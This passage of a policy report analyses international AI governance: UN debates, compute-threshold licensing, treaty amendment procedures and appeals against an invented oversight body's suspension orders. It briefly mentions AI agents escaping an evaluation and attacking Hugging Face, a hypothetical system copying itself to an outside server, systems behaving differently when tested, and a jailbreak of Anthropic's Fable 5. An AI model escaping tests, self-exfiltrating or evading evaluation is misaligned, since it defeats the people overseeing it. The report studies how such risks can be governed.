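"Oversight" could mean that independent experts test models and report what they find, or that an international body checks whether governments make their companies comply, which would require governments to accept outside inspectors. Guterres seems to have meant something closer to the first. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he wanted national approaches that work together and did not ask every country to adopt the same one. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze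 controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes that the summit was not meant to adopt a treaty or binding rules.

Common methods would still help countries that cannot test AI systems themselves. Mediafax cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Guterres has proposed a fund to build these countries' abilities and hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing declaration named no donors. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

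Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them, and that a government buying an AI system should be able to insist on an off switch. In a video message, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

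Neither idea needs a new institution or American consent. But a company can refuse conditions from Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, much more easily than conditions from the European Union. Small states could perhaps make up for this by buying together.

### The vote in the Second Committee

The next day in New York, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The committee deals with economic questions and includes every member state. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42.

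The Russian draft resolution would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss the non-military use of AI in development. It opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, and calls for wider access for developing countries. It also requires anyone who builds or uses AI to respect human rights. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

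The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. That process was presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact, to which the second Dialogue is supposed to contribute. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to the procedure. Russia denied that its draft duplicated existing work.

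Most of these objections were about who sets the UN's agenda on AI and when, and had little to do with whether the UN should discuss AI. The EU had welcomed the panel, and only two states had voted against appointing it. A functionalist would call the dispute over the agenda a constitutional question, even though nothing in the draft would bind anyone. Some governments may also have found it hard to support a human rights clause that North Korea had co-sponsored.

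Some of the doubts came from countries that might have been expected to support the draft. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

The full Assembly will consider the text in December. It will probably pass, because the same states vote there, but it will still be only a recommendation. In an organisation that gave every state one vote and made binding rules by simple majority, a majority like the one behind this text could overrule the United States, the European Union and Japan together, so they would probably refuse to join.

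### Models for a new institution

Researchers were proposing stronger bodies well before the incidents of 2026. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) outlined four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on the risks and opportunities, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together. The UN's panel now does much of what the paper proposed for the commission, but without the other three institutions.

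*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven types by function, shown in the table. This report adds the last column and some of the precedents, and the matches are loose.

| Function | Precedent | Nearest AI equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The UN's scientific panel |
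| Building political consensus and setting norms | UN climate conferences, G7, G20 | The Global Dialogue |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | ITU standards, the Council of Europe's treaty |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | The EU, for its own market only |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | The US–China incident channel |
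| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Proposals such as the AI Safety Project |
| Sharing benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Guterres's proposed fund |

Governments have made the most progress on the types of institution that require them to give up the least. Maas and Villalobos partly expected this. They warned that people who model AI institutions on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much the world has changed, since states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies. They also noted that American policy was moving away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. One critic they cite argues that even a scientific panel might struggle, because AI experts still disagree about some of the basic risks, whereas the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments.

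The newer proposals focus on verification, or checking that developers and states keep their promises. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed, though not those of the United States or China. The signatories want mandatory testing before developers release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to do the job. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. A few days later Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.

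China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A post on Völkerrechtsblog develops the idea into a treaty body with binding standards for high-risk uses, standing committees of safety specialists, a facility for evaluating frontier models and an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and governments would have an equal voice. Every state would have an equal place in the main assembly, which, as the post argues, would help protect the global South. But the post also says that members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often deadlock because their interests differ, and it is hard to see why an AI organisation would have less trouble. The post suggests starting with a framework convention and adding obligations later, which makes it easier to begin but postpones the hardest bargaining.

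In a November 2026 paper, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia argues against a general licensing regime. According to Biometric Update's summary, his alternative would apply only where a model has serious cyber capabilities and people are foreseeably exposed to those capabilities. Developers would then have to notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and limit who can use the model. This would spare smaller developers and security researchers a lot of delay. But it relies on someone recognising a dangerous capability in time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did it during an evaluation meant to measure their capabilities.

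### The model body

The *model body* is an invented treaty organisation with stronger powers than most of these proposals would grant. It does not describe any government's plan. This report uses it as a common example to compare what the three variants of international constitutionalism would require. The earlier examples of an AI organisation's licences and suspension orders refer to the same body.

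The body has three powers. Anyone who wants to train an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, the *compute threshold*, must first get a licence from the body. Its inspectors can enter the data centre, examine records and check that the developer is keeping to the licence. If they find a serious danger or a breach, the body can order the developer to suspend the training run. The body has no police, so the member state where the run is taking place has to enforce the order.

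Computing power is a convenient basis for a licence because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, which are hard to hide. It is a less reliable measure of danger because a small system can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A licence would also have to cover how the developer tests the system after training. A licence that covered only training would have given the body no authority over the July evaluation from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

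The IAEA, the obvious comparison, inspects nuclear sites but does not license reactors or order them to shut down. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The model body could suspend a run without asking the Council. Someone would therefore have to decide who sets its compute threshold, how its members vote and where a developer or a state can appeal.

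## Changing the rules on AI fast enough

The three variants of international constitutionalism differ first on how much lawmaking power states should give the model body. Functionalists start with this question because enabling institutions to make law is the first function on Dunoff and Trachtman's list. Normative constitutionalists fear that people will be bound by rules that neither they nor their parliaments accepted. Drafters of a global text want the core rules to be hard to change, so that a temporary majority cannot rewrite them. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos leave open whether a new AI institution should decide by consensus or simple majority, and how states should update its mandate as AI develops.

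### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose the treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. If this algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 2.8 × 10²⁴, a thirty-sixth of the threshold, if it improves sixfold. In either case, a developer could build the kind of system the drafters had in mind without needing a licence.

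Neither rate is certain. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited work showing that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a faster fall for Meta's LLaMA models, about four- to eightfold a year, with wide margins of error.

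Their calculation assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but suggests that the gain at very small scales could be only twentyfold, or about 1.35-fold a year. It also attributes 72 percent of the gain measured at 2023 scales (in logarithmic terms) to one design change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer. If progress comes in rare jumps, a threshold could stay accurate for years and then be badly wrong within months.

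Compute is also only a proxy for capability. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer during inference, when it produces answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a system that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. This hundredfold difference exceeds two years of sixfold efficiency gains, and none of the threshold rules the paper examines covers inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

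Hooker's criticism is strongest against compute thresholds that nobody can revise. Thresholds still have one practical advantage, because inspectors can estimate a training run's compute before it starts but can test what a system does only once it exists.

Proposals for AI treaties differ widely in the limits they set on training computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. These four would ban training above 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, depending on the proposal, and would license or monitor it from thresholds between 10²² and 10²⁵. The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Efficiency gains would make up that difference in just over six years if efficiency tripled each year, and in just under four if it grew sixfold each year.

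Some legislators have let officials revise the figure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act gave this task to the EU's AI Office, President Biden's 2023 executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce, and California's bill SB 1047 would have given it to a state agency. Only the European arrangement survives, since President Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill. In all three cases, a legislature or a president could have taken the power back. The model body would have no legislature above it, so its founders would need to write the limits on this power into the treaty.

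A fixed threshold also favours governments that want lax rules. It allows more capable AI systems every year, so these governments can loosen the rules just by stopping the others from agreeing on a new number, without having to win a vote.

### How treaties change in practice

Under the ordinary procedure, states adopt an amendment and then wait for enough governments to ratify it, as they do with the UN Charter. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, amends its founding convention this way. Members receive the text at least six months before the Assembly considers it, and two-thirds must vote for it. It takes effect twelve months after two-thirds of all members have accepted it. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, an amendment that enlarged the IMO's governing council was adopted on 4 November 1993 and entered into force on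 7 November 2002. The United Nations list of acceptances shows that Algeria did not accept it until December 1996. Another enlargement, adopted in December 2021, was still not in force in April 2024.

These delays can happen without any opposition, because a small ministry with many treaties to process has little reason to hurry. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect. The IMO then gave up on the ordinary procedure for technical rules.

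In 1974 governments adopted a new safety convention that allowed amendment by *tacit acceptance*, which treats silence as consent. After an IMO committee adopts a technical amendment, governments have a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If there are too few objections to block the amendment, the governments that objected are exempt from it. Amendments now generally take effect in 18 to 24 months.

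Amendments to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, can enter into force no sooner than 16 months after adoption. The IMO's environment committee adopted new emission limits for the north-east Atlantic around 1 May 2026, and they enter into force on 1 September 2027. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) adds that ships will have another year before the limits apply to them.

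Tacit acceptance has worked less well for an expensive rule. In April 2025 the same committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that emit too much. The committee was due to adopt it that October, but the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The framework would then have had to wait until two-thirds of governments, with at least half of world tonnage, formally accepted it. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) points out that the text contained fixed dates based on tacit acceptance, so under explicit acceptance some duties might have started before the rules were in force.

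The committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year, as CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025) reports. It never voted on which procedure to use. In December 2026 it again failed to adopt the framework, and talks are expected to continue in 2027, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). The dispute also delayed the uncontroversial Atlantic limits, which were part of the same package, by six months. Tacit acceptance saves time only after a vote, so it cannot help governments that are unable to reach one.

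The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further because outvoted states cannot opt out. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by an *adjustment*, based on an expert assessment. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after the official notice.

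The first adjustments, of 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records another set, adopted on 7 December 1995 and in effect from 5 August 1996. Each set took about eight months to take effect. The changes were substantial, since the 1990 decision turned a planned halving of the main ozone-destroying gases into a complete phase-out.

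Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties' power to adjust covers only how far and how fast to cut listed chemicals. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 the parties agreed to add a group of refrigerants called HFCs, and that amendment took effect in January 2019. By most accounts, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so there is no record of how a large producer would react to losing a vote.

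The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate procedure for its *schedules*, the lists of chemicals that states have to declare and open to inspection. Any party can object to a change, but the objection sends the proposal to the full membership and does not exempt the objector. States first used this procedure to add the novichok nerve agents, after someone used one against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the main steps:

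- On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change.
- On 14 January 2019, the Executive Council approved it. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.
- On 25 February, the Council voted down a rival package from Russia.
- On 9 April, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference.
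- In November, the conference adopted both by consensus, after Russia had modified its own.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) confirms the effective date. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* notes that Russia changed its position once the others accepted its additions.

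In August 2020, just over two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a related nerve agent not listed in any of the schedules. The poisoning was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. An outdated list therefore weakens the inspections but leaves the ban intact, which is a useful model for AI.

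The IAEA's Additional Protocol shows that changing rules can be slow and incomplete when every state has to consent to the change. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state decides whether to conclude one. More than 140 have done so. The American agreement took effect only in January 2009. Iran signed one in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. The procedure protects each state's right to refuse new obligations, but it also lets the states that worry inspectors most stay out.

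The table shows how far a compute threshold could fall behind while each of the other procedures ran its course.

| Procedure | Before the vote | From vote to effect | Efficiency gain over the whole period, at 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (IMO council, 1993) | At least 6 months | 9 years | Over 30,000-fold | Over 20 million-fold |
| Tacit acceptance (MARPOL) | About 6 months | 16 months | 7-fold | 27-fold |
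| Montreal adjustment (1995) | At least 6 months | 8 months | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| Chemical schedules (2018–20) | 13 months | 6 months | 6-fold | 19-fold |

Neither rate is likely to last nine years, so the figures in the first row are not forecasts. But even under the Montreal procedure, a threshold would be four to eight times too high on the day a correction took effect.

### Rules for the model body

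The best design probably combines several of these procedures. The version below is hypothetical, like the model body, and its exact numbers matter less than how it divides the rules.

| Rules | Where they sit | Who changes them | Opt-out | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, powers, voting rules, appeals, lowest permitted threshold | Treaty articles | Two-thirds of members, by ratification | None, but a member can leave | Probably years |
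| Compute threshold and how to count compute | First annex | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority of states that host large data centres and a majority of the rest | None | 60 days' notice, then 90 days to take effect |
| New regulated activities, such as inference | Second annex | The same vote, then tacit acceptance | For a state that objects in time | Six months after the vote |
| Emergency rules | Order of an elected council | Three-quarters of the council | None | Immediate, but they lapse after 90 days |

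The articles would also contain a general duty, modelled on the chemical weapons ban, not to train or test a system in a way that seriously endangers people in other countries. A developer that stayed just below the threshold could still violate that duty, though inspectors might not find out in time.

Members should change the threshold through the fastest ordinary procedure. If that takes five months from notice to effect, efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1 in the meantime. Members might still fail to agree, so the annex should also lower the threshold automatically, for example to a third of its level each year, unless they vote for a different figure. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years, compared with 36 times if it had stayed fixed. If efficiency improved only 1.35-fold a year, the threshold would be about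 five times too low, and developers would need licences for runs that the drafters had meant to exempt. A threshold that is too low would burden developers, but the mistake would be easier to notice because they would complain.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its Executive Council to reach consensus before relaxing a threshold or weakening other provisions, which the drafters see as protection against short-term pressure. It also provides for a conference every three years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, it would improve 27-fold between conferences, and at sixfold a year it would improve 216-fold. The consensus rule would therefore make thresholds hard to relax but do less to keep them effective. The drafters accept that three years may be too long, and suggest that the treaty could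 borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's easier procedure for technical changes.

The hypothetical rules would limit what members delegate by setting a lowest permitted threshold of 10²³. An automatic cut to a third each year would take the threshold from 10²⁶ to that minimum in a little over six years, and the body could then go lower only by amending the treaty. A parliament would therefore know before ratifying how far the threshold could fall without its consent. This only partly answers Kumm's worry about bodies that create new obligations after parliaments have approved a treaty, because a threshold a thousand times lower could bring universities and small companies under a regime that legislators had intended for a few large companies.

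Opt-outs are riskier for AI than for shipping. A ship from a country that has rejected a safety rule still has to enter foreign ports, where officials can inspect it, but a developer can train a system in an objecting country and offer it over the internet everywhere else. The second annex should therefore let other members treat systems from an objecting state as unlicensed and keep them off their markets. Members with large markets could do this effectively, but a market ban would not contain an agent that escaped during a test.

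The body would need emergency rules for cases like the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The council could have ordered developers everywhere to isolate similar tests immediately, and the full membership would have had 90 days to turn the order into a lasting rule before it lapsed. The World Health Organization's temporary recommendations in a health emergency also expire after three months unless it renews them, though they are not binding. The treaty should also forbid the council from reissuing a lapsed order under another name, because governments often find reasons to prolong an emergency.

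### Capture, mission creep and withdrawal

A powerful state or industry could still capture the body. While the IMO was considering its climate framework in 2025, the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea supported the framework in April but abstained in the October vote to adjourn. Threats may not explain all of these changes, but giving every state a vote does not protect governments from pressure by a stronger country they depend on for trade.

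Weighted votes carry the opposite danger. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the countries voting for an adjustment had to account for at least half of all consumption of the regulated chemicals, so the largest users could have blocked one together. The 1990 London Amendment replaced this rule with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries. A rule that weighted votes by computing power would give the United States and China most of the voting weight. Separate majorities are fairer to everyone else, though states with large data centres could still block a proposal as a group.

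The automatic cut makes this kind of capture harder, because a government that wanted a looser threshold would have to win a majority for it. But the cut could also help the largest AI companies, which can afford licences more easily than their competitors. These companies have another advantage because they know how much their own efficiency has improved, while the body would have to ask them. Licences should therefore require developers to report those gains to the body confidentially, and the body's experts should have no financial stake in the companies.

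Mission creep was also an issue at the IMO. BIMCO reports that several governments thought a fund that collects money from ships went beyond MARPOL's scope, while the IMO's legal division advised that the parties could decide to use the treaty this way. Under that advice, a majority could judge the extent of its own powers. A majority in the model body could similarly extend its powers by redefining "training" in the first annex to include inference, which would avoid the tacit acceptance procedure and its opt-outs. The treaty could let a third of the members insist on the slower route for any proposal. Opponents of a sensible change would sometimes abuse this right, but they would delay the change only by months, and the members could use an emergency rule in the meantime.

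Withdrawal is the hardest test of majority voting. Under the cost model from constitutional economics, a right to leave makes states more willing to accept majority votes, because it limits what they can lose by being outvoted. But if the United States could leave the model body at short notice, other members would hesitate to outvote it, giving it an unwritten veto. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty only three months. A year seems better for AI, with a rule that inspectors may stay until every run that began before the notice has ended. That would prevent a state from leaving just to finish a suspended run, though no clause could stop a government that was prepared to break the treaty.

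### How much delegation states would accept

Existing treaties are weak evidence of what governments would accept on AI. Parties to the Montreal Protocol knew which chemicals they were regulating, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI, and governments see it as a source of military and economic power.

How states behave after losing a vote would be better evidence of whether they accept delegation than the texts they have signed. The IMO's negotiations in 2027 may provide a case. If members adopted the climate rules by tacit acceptance over American objections, and most shipping states then applied them, that would suggest states can accept delegation on expensive subjects as well as technical ones. If the rules passed only with explicit acceptance, or with the charges removed, the first annex would look too ambitious. The European Commission's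 use of its power to revise the AI Act's threshold would also be relevant, though EU members are not typical, having accepted majority voting for decades.

Governments could also run a trial before negotiating a treaty. The scientific panel could publish estimates of efficiency gains every six months, and willing states could vote on a non-binding compute threshold under the same voting rule as the first annex. Before each vote, each government would say whether it would apply the result if it lost. Some answers would be insincere because they would commit governments to nothing, so it would help to compare them with what governments did with their domestic thresholds after each vote. If most governments that host large data centres ignored the votes they lost, the founders would have to move the compute threshold to tacit acceptance and tolerate opt-outs.

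## Challenging an AI oversight body's decisions

Majority votes and opt-outs protect governments, but they do not help a developer that thinks the model body stopped its training run by mistake, or people who think the body failed to stop a run it should have stopped. Normative constitutionalists want someone independent to hear such complaints. Functionalists would also ask how review affects the body's ability to act, since an order to stop a dangerous run does little good if lawyers can delay it for a year.

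Suppose a developer is ten weeks into a licensed run. An intelligence service tells the model body that the company has concealed a test in which the unfinished system copied itself to an outside server. The tip came from an employee, and any further detail might expose him. The body orders a suspension and tells the developer only that it has reliable information about a serious danger. The host government enforces the order that evening. No court has decided a case like this, so what follows about the model body is inference from other cases.

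### The shutdown of June 2026

A fairly similar case arose in the United States in June 2026, although it involved finished systems and a single government. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company received a letter from the Commerce Department three days later, at 5:21 p.m. The letter barred foreign nationals from both models unless the company obtained a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* cites a customer's claim that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

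The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including competitors', found the same software vulnerabilities, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish its reasons at the time. Outsiders therefore could not compare the two accounts.

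The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Export-control law offered little review in that time. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, at the time Jeffrey Kessler. His superior, the Commerce Secretary, had sent the letter. An appeal does not suspend an order unless the Under Secretary agrees, and he has no fixed deadline to decide the appeal. The statute (reproduced on govinfo) exempts export controls from the ordinary law on judicial review of American agencies. Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or had no authority at all, but these are hard to win, and the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

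The directive's legality was open to question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied to all foreign nationals. It also doubts that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, relying on what MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes as a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the suit when access returned, so no judge ruled on the directive.

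The shutdown ended through negotiation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including earlier access for government testers and computing power for government research. A company that cannot get a quick ruling has to bargain and may concede things that have little to do with the danger. The government can reply that the pressure worked, since Anthropic also built a filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases.

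### Who may complain, and about what

The developer is the obvious complainant in the invented case, but the same suspension, or a refusal to order one, affects other people.

| Complainant | Decision to challenge | Right or interest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Suspension, refused licence, inspection | Fair hearing, property | It cannot see the evidence |
| State | A suspension on its territory, or inaction over a run elsewhere | Its rights under the treaty | It may trade the complaint for something else |
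| Employee under inspection | A search of her home, phone or messages | Privacy | Her employer may not defend her |
| User | Loss of a system already in use | Contract, livelihood | There may be millions of users |
| Member of the public | Refusal to suspend, or a decision to lift a suspension | Life, health | She may not know that the run exists |

Existing human rights law would cover these people unevenly. The European Convention protects companies' property and their right to a fair hearing, while the UN's Human Rights Committee hears complaints only from individuals. The model body's treaty would therefore need its own list of procedural rights, including notice, reasons for decisions and a hearing.

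The number of appeals would be hardest to manage if users could bring them. Users lose nothing when a training run stops, because they never had the system, but they can lose a lot when the body suspends a released one. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In another export-control dispute, over chip sales to China, Lawfare argued that competitors, cloud providers and customers could all sue if the licences injured them. A treaty body that heard every such complaint separately would have little time for other work. It could instead let users submit evidence in the developer's case, and give them their own appeal only if the developer settles or doesn't challenge the decision.

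The employee needs a separate right to challenge a search of her private messages, because her employer might be happy to blame her for hiding the test. She should be able to demand that someone outside the inspectorate authorise the search, and to complain about it afterwards even if the suspension was justified.

Review of general rules should be narrower. A developer should not be able to appeal against the compute threshold just because it would prefer a higher one. States could still argue that a vote on the threshold exceeded the powers granted by the treaty.

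### Secret evidence

Another dispute involving Anthropic suggests how a hearing can catch factual mistakes. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge ruled for the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that officials had wrongly believed Anthropic could disable or alter models already running on military systems. The judge thought the company would easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. She held that, without a particular reason for urgency, the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company before designating it.

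In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way in a parallel case, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough. The court was applying a different statute, and the Defense Secretary had found an urgent national security interest. His department nevertheless allowed 180 days to remove the software, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Replacing software takes time, but a short hearing would probably have fitted into those months. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic was contesting the ruling in November.

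A hearing before suspension is harder to justify in the invented case, because a warning would give the developer time to delete records, much as it would have let Kadi move his money. The body can suspend first, but it should hear the developer within days.

The developer can say little in its defence if it does not know the accusation. British and Canadian courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who examine secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. Once they have seen the evidence, these advocates generally cannot discuss it with that person. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must at least learn enough to give such an advocate useful instructions. A company whose run has been stopped has lost less than a person in prison, so courts might accept a less detailed summary. Telling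 the company that it is accused of hiding a test result would let it answer, though in a small team even that might identify the informant.

The evidence usually belongs to a government, which may not want foreign judges to read it. In 2009, for example, the IAEA reported that limits some member states had placed on sharing documents with Iran made it harder to discuss the allegations in them. The model body's treaty could forbid it to rely on evidence its reviewer is not allowed to see. Governments would then withhold some tips, a few of which might be important. But without that rule, a rival state could stop a training run by making an accusation nobody could check.

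The judges in Kadi's sanctions case could not test whether he had financed terrorists, but experts can often test a suspended AI system. The oversight body could therefore treat intelligence as police treat an informant's tip, which may justify a search but seldom a conviction. It would stop the run on the basis of the secret report, examine the saved system and the company's logs, and then rely on results it can show the developer. This works less well if the danger comes from the staff, such as a plan to sell the system to a foreign army, or if the system behaves differently when tested.

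### Whether the suspension holds meanwhile

The complaint that review is too slow applies mainly when an appeal lifts the order. If the suspension stays in force during the appeal, delay hurts the developer but the public remains protected. Developers save copies of a system throughout training, so a harmless run can usually resume where it stopped, but it may be impossible to recall a system that has escaped. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents a similar argument as the government's side of the June dispute: officials stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

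A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let *p* be the probability that the run is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous run continues, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Suspension has the lower expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose that delay costs the developer $10 million a day and that the harm would be $30 billion. A 30-day suspension costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds about 1 percent. A year's suspension costs $3.65 billion and is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 11 percent. The body could therefore act on a weak tip at first, but should need better evidence to keep the run suspended.

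Most early suspensions would then turn out to be unnecessary. If each suspended run had a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, the body would be right to order a month's pause, but 49 of every 50 runs it stopped would be harmless. This is a good reason to review suspensions quickly and to compensate developers from licence fees when the suspicion proves wrong.

The formula also gives too much power to anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster. If *H* is $3 trillion, a 0.12 percent chance justifies a year-long suspension, and almost any rumour would be enough. Competitors and hostile governments would soon notice and submit more false tips. A right to be free from arbitrary orders helps here because it does not weaken as the claimed danger grows. The body should need some specific evidence, however bad the outcome might be.

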